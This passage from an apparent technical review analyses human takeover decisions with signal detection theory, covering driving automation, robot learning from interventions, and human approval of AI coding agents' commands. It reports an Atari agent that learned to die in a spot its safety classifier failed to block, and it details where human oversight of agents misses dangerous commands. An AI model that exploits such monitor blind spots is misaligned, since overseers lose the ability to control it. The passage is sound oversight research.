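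The evidence in their braking model is looming, the growth of the other vehicle's image as it gets closer. The model assumes that drivers compare the looming they see with the looming they expect. If ε is the difference between the two, the accumulated evidence A changes at the rate

dA/dt = kε − M + noise

The driver brakes when A reaches 1. The constant k sets how strongly looming raises A, and M lowers A at a constant rate. With the best-fitting constants, the model matched the observed braking times more closely than a lognormal curve, a standard description of reaction times. The model's divergence from the data was 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the curve.

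A good match to braking times doesn't make this a good model of supervision. The best-fitting value of M was −0.3, so the "drain" adds to the total. Even with no unexpected looming, A would reach the boundary in about 3.3 seconds on average, so the model would predict constant needless braking during normal driving. The fitting procedure didn't penalize this because it used only responses to emergencies. The researchers also excluded 11 drives that ended in crashes, which may have removed some of the latest takeovers.

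The alert had no statistically significant effect on how soon people took over, although median responses were slower without it. McDonald and colleagues point out that they had asked participants to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention to the drive. A distracted driver might benefit more from an alert.

People who supervise adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, brake later after a silent failure (one without a warning) than they do when driving themselves. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) compared two explanations. In the first, drivers expect the automation to brake, so looming, the growth of the lead car's image as it gets closer, counts as evidence only when it exceeds what they would see if the system were working. In the second, supervising makes drivers less aroused,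 so they accumulate evidence from the same looming more slowly. Both could reproduce the longer delays, but the first suggests teaching drivers how the system normally brakes, while the second suggests helping them sustain attention.

The boundary may also change as time runs out. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, proposed a model in which drivers require less and less evidence as they decide whether to brake or steer. This makes sense when waiting becomes more dangerous over time. The model applies to drivers who have already received a takeover request, so it describes how they choose a response more than how they detect a failure.

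### Takeovers after stalled progress

People who supervise robots also seem to respond to what has happened over time. *Q-OIL*'s experiment with eight people produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. To analyse this data, the researchers trained a separate reference system for each task to estimate how close the robot was to success and how good each possible action was.

*Q-OIL* reports that the quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not people took over. Recent progress was a better predictor, because takeovers tended to follow a period when the robot's estimated closeness to success had levelled off or fallen. This pattern appeared for every participant and task. If supervisors had judged each action separately, the quality of the current action should have been the better predictor.

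The researchers then built a simulated supervisor. It compares the robot's estimated closeness to success with the estimate from nine steps earlier, and takes over with a probability of 0.599 if progress has stalled and 0.377 otherwise. If stalled progress is treated as the signal, these probabilities are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They give a d′ of 0.56 and a criterion of 0.03, which would describe a supervisor with weak discrimination and almost no bias.

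But real people can't have taken over at these rates. A supervisor with these probabilities would take over on at least 38% of steps, while people took over on only 8.4% of steps in the held-out test data. The test results allow a better estimate. People took over on 17.5% of the steps that the progress rule flagged, and the rule flagged 61% of all takeovers. If it flagged a step whenever progress had stalled, the remaining rates can be calculated from the 8.4% figure. The same calculation works for a rival rule based on the quality of the current action.

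| Sign of trouble | Takeovers when the sign was present | Takeovers when it was absent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 4.6% | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 6.9% | 0.28 | 1.35 |

Takeovers were more closely linked to stalled progress than to poor actions, but the link was still weak. On these figures, people also appear biased against stepping in. The fitted threshold for a stall is negative, so the rule counts a stall only if the robot lost ground over the nine steps, not if it stood still.

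The sample is small, and the thousands of steps within each run are not independent evidence. The participants were already familiar with robots and supervised only simulated ones. If the researchers told them to step in when progress was too slow, the main finding partly reflects those instructions.

Scoring every step separately also lowers these hit rates. A supervisor who watches a stall for nine steps and takes over on the tenth gets nine misses and one hit, even though waiting may have been sensible.

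### How the scoring window changes d′ and c

An analyst can avoid this by counting a takeover as a hit if it comes within a set time after the failure begins. The result then depends on the length of that window. Suppose supervisor A catches 40 of 100 failures within two seconds, 60 within four seconds and 69 within eight. A still interrupts 6.7% of normal attempts.

| Scoring window | H | d′ | c |
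|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 s | 0.60 | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| 8 s | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

A looks less sensitive and more reluctant to take over when the window is short, even though A's behaviour is the same. The best window ends at the last moment when a takeover could still prevent the damage, and that moment may differ between failures.

A long window also has a problem, because it counts takeovers that have nothing to do with the failure. Someone who isn't watching and takes over at random, with a probability of 1% each second, would "catch" 18% of failures within 20 seconds. If the analyst divided normal operation into five-second windows, the false-alarm rate would be 5% and the measured d′ would be 0.75, even though this person has no sensitivity. Using windows of equal length for failures and normal operation would reduce the measured d′ to zero.

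The steering experiment shows how much the results can depend on which trials count as failures. After removing the trials with early takeovers, Mole and colleagues found that drivers took over before the end of 85.6% of trials. With the 2.5% of early takeovers as the false-alarm rate, that gives a d′ of 3.0 and a criterion of 0.45. However, some failures were too gradual to take the car off the road before the trial ended. Cars left the road only after a takeover, so drivers must have taken over in every trial where the drift would otherwise have taken the car off the road in time. If only those trials count as failures, the hit rate is 100%, d′ is much higher and the criterion becomes negative, which makes the same drivers seem quick to intervene instead of reluctant.

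The opposite difficulty arises when the takeover is the only sign of when a failure began. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, trained a system to detect a sandwich-making robot's mistakes, partly on records of human takeovers. Operators react some time after a mistake starts, so the failure label begins 1.5 seconds before each takeover. Training leaves out the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, when the robot's state is uncertain. Leaving out the same period when scoring a supervisor or an alarm would remove many of the hardest moments and so raise the measured d′.

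Adding these labels to hand-marked mistakes raised the detector's average precision, which measures how well it ranks failing moments above normal ones, from 0.38 to 0.82. But Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the test labels also came from takeovers. The score therefore measures agreement with the operators, and a failure they never noticed would count as normal operation.

### Late takeovers in robot learning

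A late takeover can fail to prevent damage and can also reduce what a robot learns. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor takes over only just before the robot would crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path.

Researchers tested the effect of takeover delay on a simulated humanoid supervised by a computer program. Their measure of how often the humanoid's runs ended early rose from 2.14 after training on takeovers with little delay to 4.33 with an average delay and 6.69 with a long one. The training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the timing.

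However, the earliest takeover isn't always the most useful. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a program took over from a simulated robot at one of six fixed steps in a drawer-opening task. After training on the same number of corrective actions, the robot succeeded in 42% of attempts when the takeovers were immediate and 78% when they came at step 80. With immediate takeovers, much of the training data covers movements that the robot can already make. This is compatible with the humanoid results, which concern delay after errors have begun.

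Zhu and colleagues also build delay into their model of the supervisor, who takes over when the errors in a recent window of time add up to more than a threshold. This resembles Page's rule, except that errors drop out of the total after a fixed time. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher threshold and intervenes later. When people supervised simulated cars in their study, delays occurred without any prompting, sometimes because the person didn't react in time and sometimes because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

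After each of these takeovers, the person rated how serious the situation had become on a four-point scale. The learning method used the ratings to work out which earlier actions had probably led to the takeover. On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a standard method that ignores delay. Some of the improvement came from data collected during additional driving without a supervisor, and the rate was 50% without those data. The rate was 58% when the researchers replaced people's ratings with the threshold each person had been aiming for.

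## How detection errors become errors in training data

Many methods that train robots on takeovers assume that a takeover marks bad behaviour, that the absence of one marks acceptable behaviour, and that labelling errors are random, so enough data will average them out. None of these assumptions holds for the supervisors described so far. How much that matters depends on the kind of error and on how the learner, the program that trains on the record, uses takeovers.

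Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use the simplest form of the inference. They train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more of a numerical reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid takeovers. The supervisor doesn't have to be perfect, because Luo and colleagues assume only that the supervisor is more likely to take over when the robot acts badly. They point out that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

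### The first two premises

The first premise fails even for an ideal supervisor, who follows the cost rule exactly. With a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 50 to 1, only 5–20% of that supervisor's takeovers respond to a real failure, depending on the base rate, so a learner that labels every takeover as a failure is wrong at least 80% of the time. When a takeover does respond to a real failure, the decision that caused the failure may have come much earlier, as with the robot that veers toward a tree. Reinforcement learning can handle part of this problem because it passes the penalty back to the steps that led to the takeover.

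The second premise looks safer largely because failures are rare. At a base rate of 1%, nothing was wrong in 99.7% of the same supervisor's non-takeovers, but a learner that called every attempt normal would be right 99% of the time. The supervisor still misses 26% of failures, and the record shows all of them as acceptable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment with a robot arm and coloured shapes described above, lists accurate judgement of when to correct among the assumptions of earlier methods, but its participants both missed failures and corrected the robot needlessly.

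A learner can also avoid takeovers without completing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor that stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground. The supervisor had made no detection error, but the absence of a takeover showed only that the craft wasn't descending dangerously.

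### When errors depend only on the true state

The third premise has a precise version. Let s be the situation as the learner records it, such as a camera image and the positions of the arm's joints, and let η(s) be the true probability that the robot is failing in that situation. Suppose the supervisor takes over in a share H of failures and a share F of non-failures, whatever the situation. Failures with a takeover then make up a share H·η(s) of occasions, and needless takeovers make up F·(1 − η(s)). Adding them gives

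P(takeover | s) = F + (H − F)·η(s)

This is a special case of a general formula for wrong labels that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan derive in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). They require the two error rates, here 1 − H and F, to add up to less than 1, which means H must exceed F. This is true of any supervisor whose d′ is above zero.

If H exceeds F, a riskier situation always has a higher takeover probability, so the ranking of situations survives. The contrast between them shrinks, however, because each difference in risk is multiplied by H − F. The cut-off also moves. A classifier that labels a situation "failure" when its takeover probability exceeds one half is really testing whether η(s) exceeds (0.5 − F)/(H − F). For the ideal supervisor at the three base rates used earlier, this gives:

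| Base rate p | H | F | H − F | Situations labelled "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.53 | η above about 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.65 | η above about 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.30 | none |

The same supervisor produces three very different classifiers. Lowering the cut-off to the owner's threshold of 2% doesn't solve the problem, because in the first two rows F alone is above 2%, so the classifier would flag every situation.

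Giving takeovers and non-takeovers equal total weight in training makes the cut-off more stable. The best classifier then flags a situation when the probability of a takeover in it is above the average for the whole record. That average is F + (H − F)·p, so the classifier flags exactly the situations in which η(s) exceeds p, and training it does not require knowing H or F. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits work from 2015 with first showing that wrong labels of this kind leave the best classifier unchanged when the two classes are weighted equally, or when the measure is the area under the ROC curve.

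With less contrast, the learner needs more data. Suppose one situation fails 5% of the time and another 15%. To tell them apart as confidently as with correct labels, the learner needs about 10 times as many attempts at the error rates in the first row, 3.5 times as many at those in the second, and 4 times as many at those in the third.

Evaluation suffers too. Imagine a detector that ranks every failing attempt above every normal one, so that the area under its ROC curve is 1. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector would score only 0.54 if an analyst tested it against the ideal supervisor's takeovers, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reason is that 92% of those takeovers interrupted normal attempts. In general,

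AUC(takeovers) − ½ = (V₁ + V₀ − 1) × (AUC(true states) − ½)

where AUC is the area under the curve, and V₁ and V₀ are the predictive values of a takeover and a non-takeover. A low score against takeovers may therefore say little about the detector.

Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor makes errors of this simple kind. It compares the robot's action with an expert's, using a separate estimate of how good each one is. It typically takes over with probability 0.95 if the expert's action is better by more than a set margin, and 0.05 otherwise. If a failure is an action that falls short by more than that margin, H is 0.95 and F is 0.05, which gives a d′ of 3.3 and a criterion of 0. This supervisor is skilled and unbiased by the standards of the experiments above, but F applies to every step, so it would interrupt half of all faultless attempts within 14 steps.

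They compared this supervisor with one that took over at random, for which H equals F and the contrast is zero. The scores below are averages over experts of different quality, and a reference expert scores 100.

| Simulated task | Takeovers based on the robot's actions | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 78 | 35 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 |

The timing of takeovers helped, but the learner still scored 91 when takeovers were random, so some of its learning came from elsewhere. It also had a small set of earlier data and could train on the expert's own actions. In another test, performance fell as the supervisor's estimates of action quality became less accurate.

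Real takeovers can also give a robot enough information to learn a task. With a human operator taking over at times, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

### When the learner sees what the supervisor saw

The formula assumes that, given the true state, nothing in the learner's record helps predict a takeover. This could be roughly true if the supervisor listens to the arm's motor while the learner has only a camera. At the opposite extreme, the learner has the same evidence x as the supervisor. The supervisor takes over whenever x is above the criterion and never when it is below, so with enough data the learner can predict every takeover.

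The classifier has learned the supervisor's cost threshold, which is a 2% risk of failure for the ideal supervisor of the arm. A classifier that predicts takeovers perfectly would label a situation with a 3% risk as a failure, although the arm would succeed there 97 times in 100. More data would only make the classifier's estimate of the 2% boundary more precise.

Supervisors with different incentives have different thresholds for taking over. The supervisor who loses part of a bonus for needless stops has a threshold of 9.1%, and the one who fears blame for dropped parts has a threshold of 0.4%. Suppose an engineer pools equal amounts of data from these two and a supervisor with the owner's threshold of 2%. In a situation with a 5% risk of failure, two of the three take over, so the learner estimates a takeover probability of 67%. At a 1% risk, only one does, and the estimate is 33%. These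 estimates reflect the spread of the supervisors' thresholds, and reading them as probabilities of failure would overstate the risk by a factor of 13 in the first case and 33 in the second.

If the classifier will stop the arm in the supervisor's place, and misses and false alarms have the same consequences as before, it should inherit the supervisor's threshold. That threshold becomes wrong when the consequences change, for example when plastic jars replace glass ones.

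Most records fall between the two extremes because the learner has some, but not all, of the supervisor's evidence. The takeover probability then rises gradually around the supervisor's threshold, and how it rises depends on both the risk of failure and how much evidence the learner and supervisor share.

### Errors that vary with the situation

Supervisors rarely make the same errors everywhere. In the general version of the formula, H and F both depend on the situation:

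P(takeover | s) = F(s) + (H(s) − F(s))·η(s)

The ranking can now reverse, so that a safer situation has more takeovers than a more dangerous one. The next table gives three examples with the robot arm.

| Cause | Safer situation | Takeovers | Riskier situation | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Vibration sets off the alarm; 2% fail | 55% | Slow slip, no alarm; 30% fail | 10% |
| Difficulty | Clear view; 10% fail | 15% | Part mostly hidden; 50% fail | 11% |
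| Fatigue | Start of the shift; 10% fail | 13% | End of the shift; 15% fail | 9% |

In the first row, the supervisor uses the best criterion after an alarm and the best one when there is no alarm, but doesn't know that vibration causes false alarms. The learner would conclude that vibration is far more dangerous than a slow slip. In the second row, the supervisor always requires evidence 1.5 standard deviations above the normal mean, while d′ falls from 3 with a clear view to 0.5 when the part is hidden. In the third row, supervisor A's criterion rises from 0.5 to 1.0 during the shift.

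The effect of fatigue is the easiest to prevent. If the arm handles easy parts in the morning and difficult ones in the evening, the learner can't separate the effect of the parts from the effect of the supervisor's fatigue. Mixing the order would give all parts the same H and F and restore the simple case. Wang and colleagues report another change over time. Their participants missed more of the necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, but that result depends on the measure whose label is in doubt.

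Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives varying errors if four conditions hold. H must exceed F everywhere, and the error rates may depend on the situation only through how risky it is. Errors must be most common where failure is about as likely as not. The share of failures missed minus the share of non-failures interrupted must not increase as situations become riskier. All three examples break the last condition. With the hidden part, this difference rises from 0 to 0.77 because poor visibility adds many misses without adding needless takeovers.

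Another of their results concerns errors that are equally common in both directions. Suppose that, in each situation, the supervisor misses a share f(s) of failures and interrupts the same share of non-failures, with f(s) below one half. The takeover probability then exceeds one half exactly where η(s) does, even if f(s) varies widely. For any other threshold t on the true risk, the right cut-off for the takeover probability is

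t + f(s)·(1 − 2t)

If the owner's threshold is 2%, the cut-off must be 12% where the error rate is 10%, and 31% where it is 30%. No single cut-off works for both, so this kind of robustness is of little use to an owner who wants to act on small risks.

### Drift as the agent improves

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on learning from interventions in Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame and blocked actions that would lead to an outcome the group had defined as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The group trained a classifier to imitate these blocks, and it then replaced the human. They set its cut-off low to avoid misses, even though this meant more needless blocks.

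The classifier prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where catastrophes were simple to recognise. An early version failed in *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment made the game repeat part of the first level, where the agent could earn more points than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The classifier apparently didn't recognise the danger there. A miss that would have been rare in the original record became frequent because the agent gained from it.

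Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. After they retrained the classifier, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A little checking can therefore have a large effect, although this is a single comparison in one game.

In the *Pong* experiment, the base rate of catastrophes fell quickly, from about one in 166 observations to about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. Labelling the 120 catastrophes in the training set took about four hours at the initial rate, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 110 days at the later one.

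The labels also become less reliable as catastrophes become rarer, because the predictive value of a block, meaning the share of blocks that stop a real catastrophe, falls. If a supervisor catches 99% of catastrophes and needlessly blocks 0.1% of safe actions, this share falls from 86% to 1% as the base rate drops. A learner that treats every block as a true catastrophe then trains on catastrophe labels that are mostly wrong.

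A supervisor who follows the cost rule adds a second kind of drift by raising the criterion as failures become rarer. Suppose an engineer pools data from three stages of the arm's training, with failure rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The ideal supervisor interrupts 44% of normal attempts in the first stage and 0.6% in the third, so a harmless habit that the arm had only in the first stage would look about 70 times worse than an equally harmless one that it picked up in the third. The supervisor interrupts only 31% of real failures in the third stage, so in the pooled data those failures would look safer than the harmless habit from the first.

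*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for automatic assistance. As a robot improves, fixed rules for when it gets help no longer suit it, and too much help later in training limits how much it practices on its own.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A takeover also hides whether the arm would have dropped the part. The record can show a drop only when the supervisor leaves the arm alone, so an analyst who used only observed outcomes would underestimate the risk. With the ideal supervisor at a base rate of 10%, only 0.6% of uninterrupted attempts fail, so the arm looks about 16 times safer than it is. A more accurate supervisor would widen this gap.

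The bias can also reverse a ranking, because the observed outcomes omit the failures that people notice most easily. The next table compares a task with obvious failures to one with subtle failures.

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 20% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attempts with a takeover | 27% | 10% |
| Failures among attempts without a takeover | 0.3% | 3.9% |

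Here, takeovers rank the two tasks correctly by danger, while observed outcomes make the safer task look 14 times as dangerous as the other. If the learner combines the two sources and counts an attempt as bad when the supervisor took over or the arm visibly failed, every failure gets the right label, and H is in effect 1. Needless takeovers are still wrongly labeled as bad, because the takeover prevented the outcome that would have corrected the label.

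Success rates have the same problem when someone helps the robot. Lin and colleagues distinguish success with assistance from the robot's own ability, and their system regularly has the robot work for a period without automatic help. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The unassisted period gets longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot strays or has to stop for safety.

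In five tasks with a real robot arm, the complete system succeeded in 90% of attempts, and a person controlled the arm for 0.8% of the operation. A method that relied on human takeovers succeeded in 84%, with a person in control for 54%. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the unassisted periods. A person could also end these periods by taking over, so the most dangerous outcomes remained unobserved.

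### Emergency stops with errors and delays

Pronovost and colleagues tested the effects of missed and needless interventions separately, using a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The supervisor was a program that could only press an emergency stop, which ended the attempt. In the basic version, the program pressed stop when the craft's action was worse than the best available one by more than a fixed margin.

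They compared two learners. One followed RLIF and simply avoided stops. The other, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also had a prior policy, a control program that had learned from demonstrations but was still far from perfect. RIFT adds a penalty for departing from that policy, so at each step it tries to maximise

−(probability of a stop) − ω × (divergence from the prior policy)

The constant ω was 0.001 in these tests. Such a small penalty hardly weakens the effect of a stop, but when many behaviours would avoid a stop, it favours those close to the demonstrations.

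The next table shows the share of landing attempts that succeeded after training with random errors. The error level for needless stops is the chance of at least one during a typical successful attempt. For missed stops, it is the chance of a miss at each step where the program should have stopped the craft.

| Error level | Needless stops: RLIF | Needless stops: RIFT | Missed stops: RLIF | Missed stops: RIFT |
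|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 20% | 63% | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 97% | 58% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 95% | 56% | 99% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 90% | 67% | 91% | 45% | 99% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 98% | 43% | 78% | 34% | 98% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

(RLIF's averages at 20%, 40% and 60% are the same for both kinds of error in the published results, but their confidence intervals differ.)

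RIFT still performed almost perfectly when the supervisor missed stops, but needless stops eventually cut its success rate from 99% to 61%. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the difference to how each error changes the data. Random misses only weaken the average penalty. If the supervisor misses 80% of the steps that deserve a stop, the average penalty at those steps falls from 1 to 0.2, but it still penalises bad behaviour. A needless stop penalises good behaviour and ends the attempt, so the learner never reaches the later states. If needless stops end nearly every good attempt, the learner gets little experience of the final approach and landing.

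The two error levels aren't directly comparable, because needless stops are counted per landing and misses per step. If a landing took 250 steps, a false-alarm rate of only 1.8% per step would give a 99% chance of a needless stop. At a given error rate per step, needless stops are therefore even more harmful than the table suggests. But a supervisor who misses 99% of bad steps still responds after 100 steps on average, if the bad behaviour lasts.

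RLIF's results don't show the same pattern. Its success rate was lowest, at 20%, when the supervisor missed 99% of bad steps, and was 59% with the highest level of needless stops. But its confidence intervals extend 14 to 25 percentage points either side of the averages, too wide to rank the two errors firmly.

When each stop came a fixed number of steps late, RLIF's success rate fell from 62% with no delay to 27–46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and to 1–2% with delays of 32 or 64, while RIFT's stayed at 99% or above. A late stop penalises whatever the craft is doing at the time, which may be harmless, and RLIF has no other information about the task.

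RIFT's advantage depends on the prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues also tested it with a prior policy that had learned only from stops and landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT brought no meaningful improvement. Results also depend on how the learner treats the end of an attempt. If it treats a stop as a true ending, after which no further reward is possible, it learns to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty, and the success rate collapses. RIFT instead estimates the value of continuing from the point where the stop occurred. All of these supervisors were programs, so the experiment tests the effects of chosen error rates but does not measure the rates that people would produce.

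### Which error does more harm

Wang and colleagues claim the opposite, that missed corrections harm learning more than needless ones. They argue that a needless correction is still consistent with the task. For example, if a person pushes the robot's arm onto a different path to the correct hole, the robot still gets an example of reaching that hole. A missed correction, however, may teach the robot that a failure was correct behaviour. They did not train a robot to test this claim.

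The two positions are compatible because they concern different learners. In Wang and colleagues' argument, a takeover supplies a better movement and its absence counts as approval. In Pronovost and colleagues' experiment, a takeover supplies no movement at all and ends the attempt. The consequences of each error depend on what the learner does:

| Use of takeovers | Effect of a missed failure | Effect of a needless takeover |
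|---|---|---|
| Copies only the supervisor's corrections | Loses an example of recovery | Adds an example that may be redundant |
| Also copies behaviour that led to no takeover | Teaches the robot to repeat the failure | Adds an example that may be redundant |
| Penalises the step before a takeover | Weakens the penalty for failure | Penalises good behaviour |
| Penalises that step and ends the attempt | Weakens the penalty for failure | Penalises good behaviour and hides later states |
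| Trains a classifier to block bad actions | May let similar failures through | May block useful actions |

Wang and colleagues' argument is strongest for the second row, and it also requires the supervisor's corrections to be good. On the simulated walking task, Luo and colleagues tested a method that copies only corrections, as in the first row. It scored 54 with their best expert and 12 with their worst, while RLIF scored at least 100 with both when takeovers depended on the quality of the robot's actions. A needless takeover by a poor supervisor can therefore add a bad example to the data.

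For learners that penalise takeovers, needless takeovers also cause a statistical problem, even if they don't end the attempt. Suppose one way of gripping a part never fails and another fails 2% of the time. If the supervisor misses half of all failures but never intervenes needlessly, the takeover rates are 0% and 1%. If the supervisor catches every failure but also interrupts half of all normal attempts, the rates are 50% and 51%. H − F is one half in both cases, but to distinguish the two grips as confidently as with correct labels, the learner needs about twice as many attempts in the first case and about 100 times as many in the second. Random misses remove some of the few informative takeovers, but random false alarms add many uninformative ones, which make the small difference between the grips harder to detect.

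This comparison holds only for random errors. If the supervisor always misses the same kind of failure, because it happens out of view or looks like normal operation, more data won't reveal it. A learner that avoids takeovers may then learn to prefer that failure, as the *Road Runner* agent did when it found a place where the classifier didn't block it. A supervisor who misses half of all failures at random may therefore provide better training data than one who catches 95% but always misses the same kind.

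## Estimating the supervisor's accuracy from intervention records

An engineer who knew H and F could correct many of these labelling errors, but an ordinary log reveals neither. If it records only whether the supervisor took over, it supplies one number,

P(takeover) = pH + (1 − p)F

and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Three very different supervisors could each take over in 50 of 1,000 attempts:

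| | Skilled supervisor, reliable arm | Inattentive supervisor, poor arm | Supervisor who takes over at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate p | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Hits | 19 | 30 | 5 |
| Missed failures | 1 | 170 | 95 |
| Needless takeovers | 31 | 20 | 45 |
| H | 95% | 15% | 5% |
| F | 3.2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| d′ | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| c | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 5% takeover rate, but we still couldn't use it to distinguish supervisors with the same takeover rate and different accuracy. If the supervisor does better than chance, the takeover rate must lie between the false-alarm rate, F, and the hit rate, H. This usefully limits F to at most 5%, but H could be anything above 5%.

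A log that also records dropped parts narrows the possibilities. The inattentive supervisor's log would contain 170 drops, so even if all 50 takeovers had prevented a drop, this supervisor would have caught only 50 of 220 failures, or 23%. The skilled supervisor's log would contain one drop. H could then be as high as 98% if every takeover responded to a real failure, or as low as zero if none did.

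### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

Records from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have the same problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic suggests that they were actively monitoring it instead.

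The interruption rates also fit other explanations. A user with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 would interrupt 5% of turns if 6% of turns failed. That rate would rise to 9% if the share of failing turns rose to 14%, perhaps because experienced users set harder tasks. It would also rise to 9% if the share of failing turns stayed at 6% and the user's criterion fell to 0.6.

Some interruptions are not responses to failures. In Anthropic's sample, where an AI model assigned the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% came from users who had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people supervising agents on websites also stepped in over preferences they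 had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Whether buying the wrong brand counts as a failure depends on how the analyst defines failure.

The definition of a takeover matters just as much. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they replied with a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure. The takeover rate is therefore 4.5% if only interruptions count, or about 50% if those replies count too. Users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better code or less scrutiny.

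Permission prompts give the user a clearer decision, because the agent asks before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. But careful users would also reject only 3% of prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless. The prompts also leave out some commands, because about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking.

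OpenAI has used users' approvals as a standard for judging an AI reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer, which decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted environment. It accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If users sometimes approve dangerous requests, some of the other 0.9% were correct rejections, and some of the acceptances repeated the users' mistakes. The researchers tested the reviewer's safety mostly on artificial cases because real traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

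### Planting failures

An analyst can measure H directly by planting failures. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, a hit rate of 13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

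A hit rate alone doesn't measure how well people recognise danger, because someone who rejected 13.6% of all commands at random would have the same hit rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use is close to the testers' false-alarm rate (F), they had a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because it combines different people and different commands.

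The same gap affects another of Anthropic's results. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Either d′ fell by 0.7, if the false-alarm rate F stayed the same, or the criterion rose by 0.7, if d′ did. A count of the safe commands that testers rejected at each stage would help show whether they became less attentive or more reluctant to reject commands.

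Planted failures have to resemble real ones. The commands Anthropic planted were obvious, so people might miss subtle ones even more often. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had less reason to be careful.

Planting failures also raises the base rate, which can change the behaviour being measured. Suppose 1% of the robot arm's attempts fail and an engineer plants failures in another 5%. For the ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 50 to 1, the best criterion falls from 0.34 to −0.58. The engineer would measure a hit rate of 94%, although the supervisor normally catches 74% of failures.

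One solution is to measure d′ during the test and the criterion afterwards. When failures are rare, nearly all attempts are normal, so the ordinary takeover rate is close to the false-alarm rate, F. In this example, a takeover rate of 9.6% and a d′ of 2 give an estimated ordinary hit rate of 76%, close to the true 74%. The method fails if the test also makes the supervisor watch more closely, because d′ would then change as well.

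Anthropic avoided most of this problem by planting only one failure per person. As a result, it needed more than a thousand people and learned almost nothing about any one person's accuracy.

### Replaying takeovers

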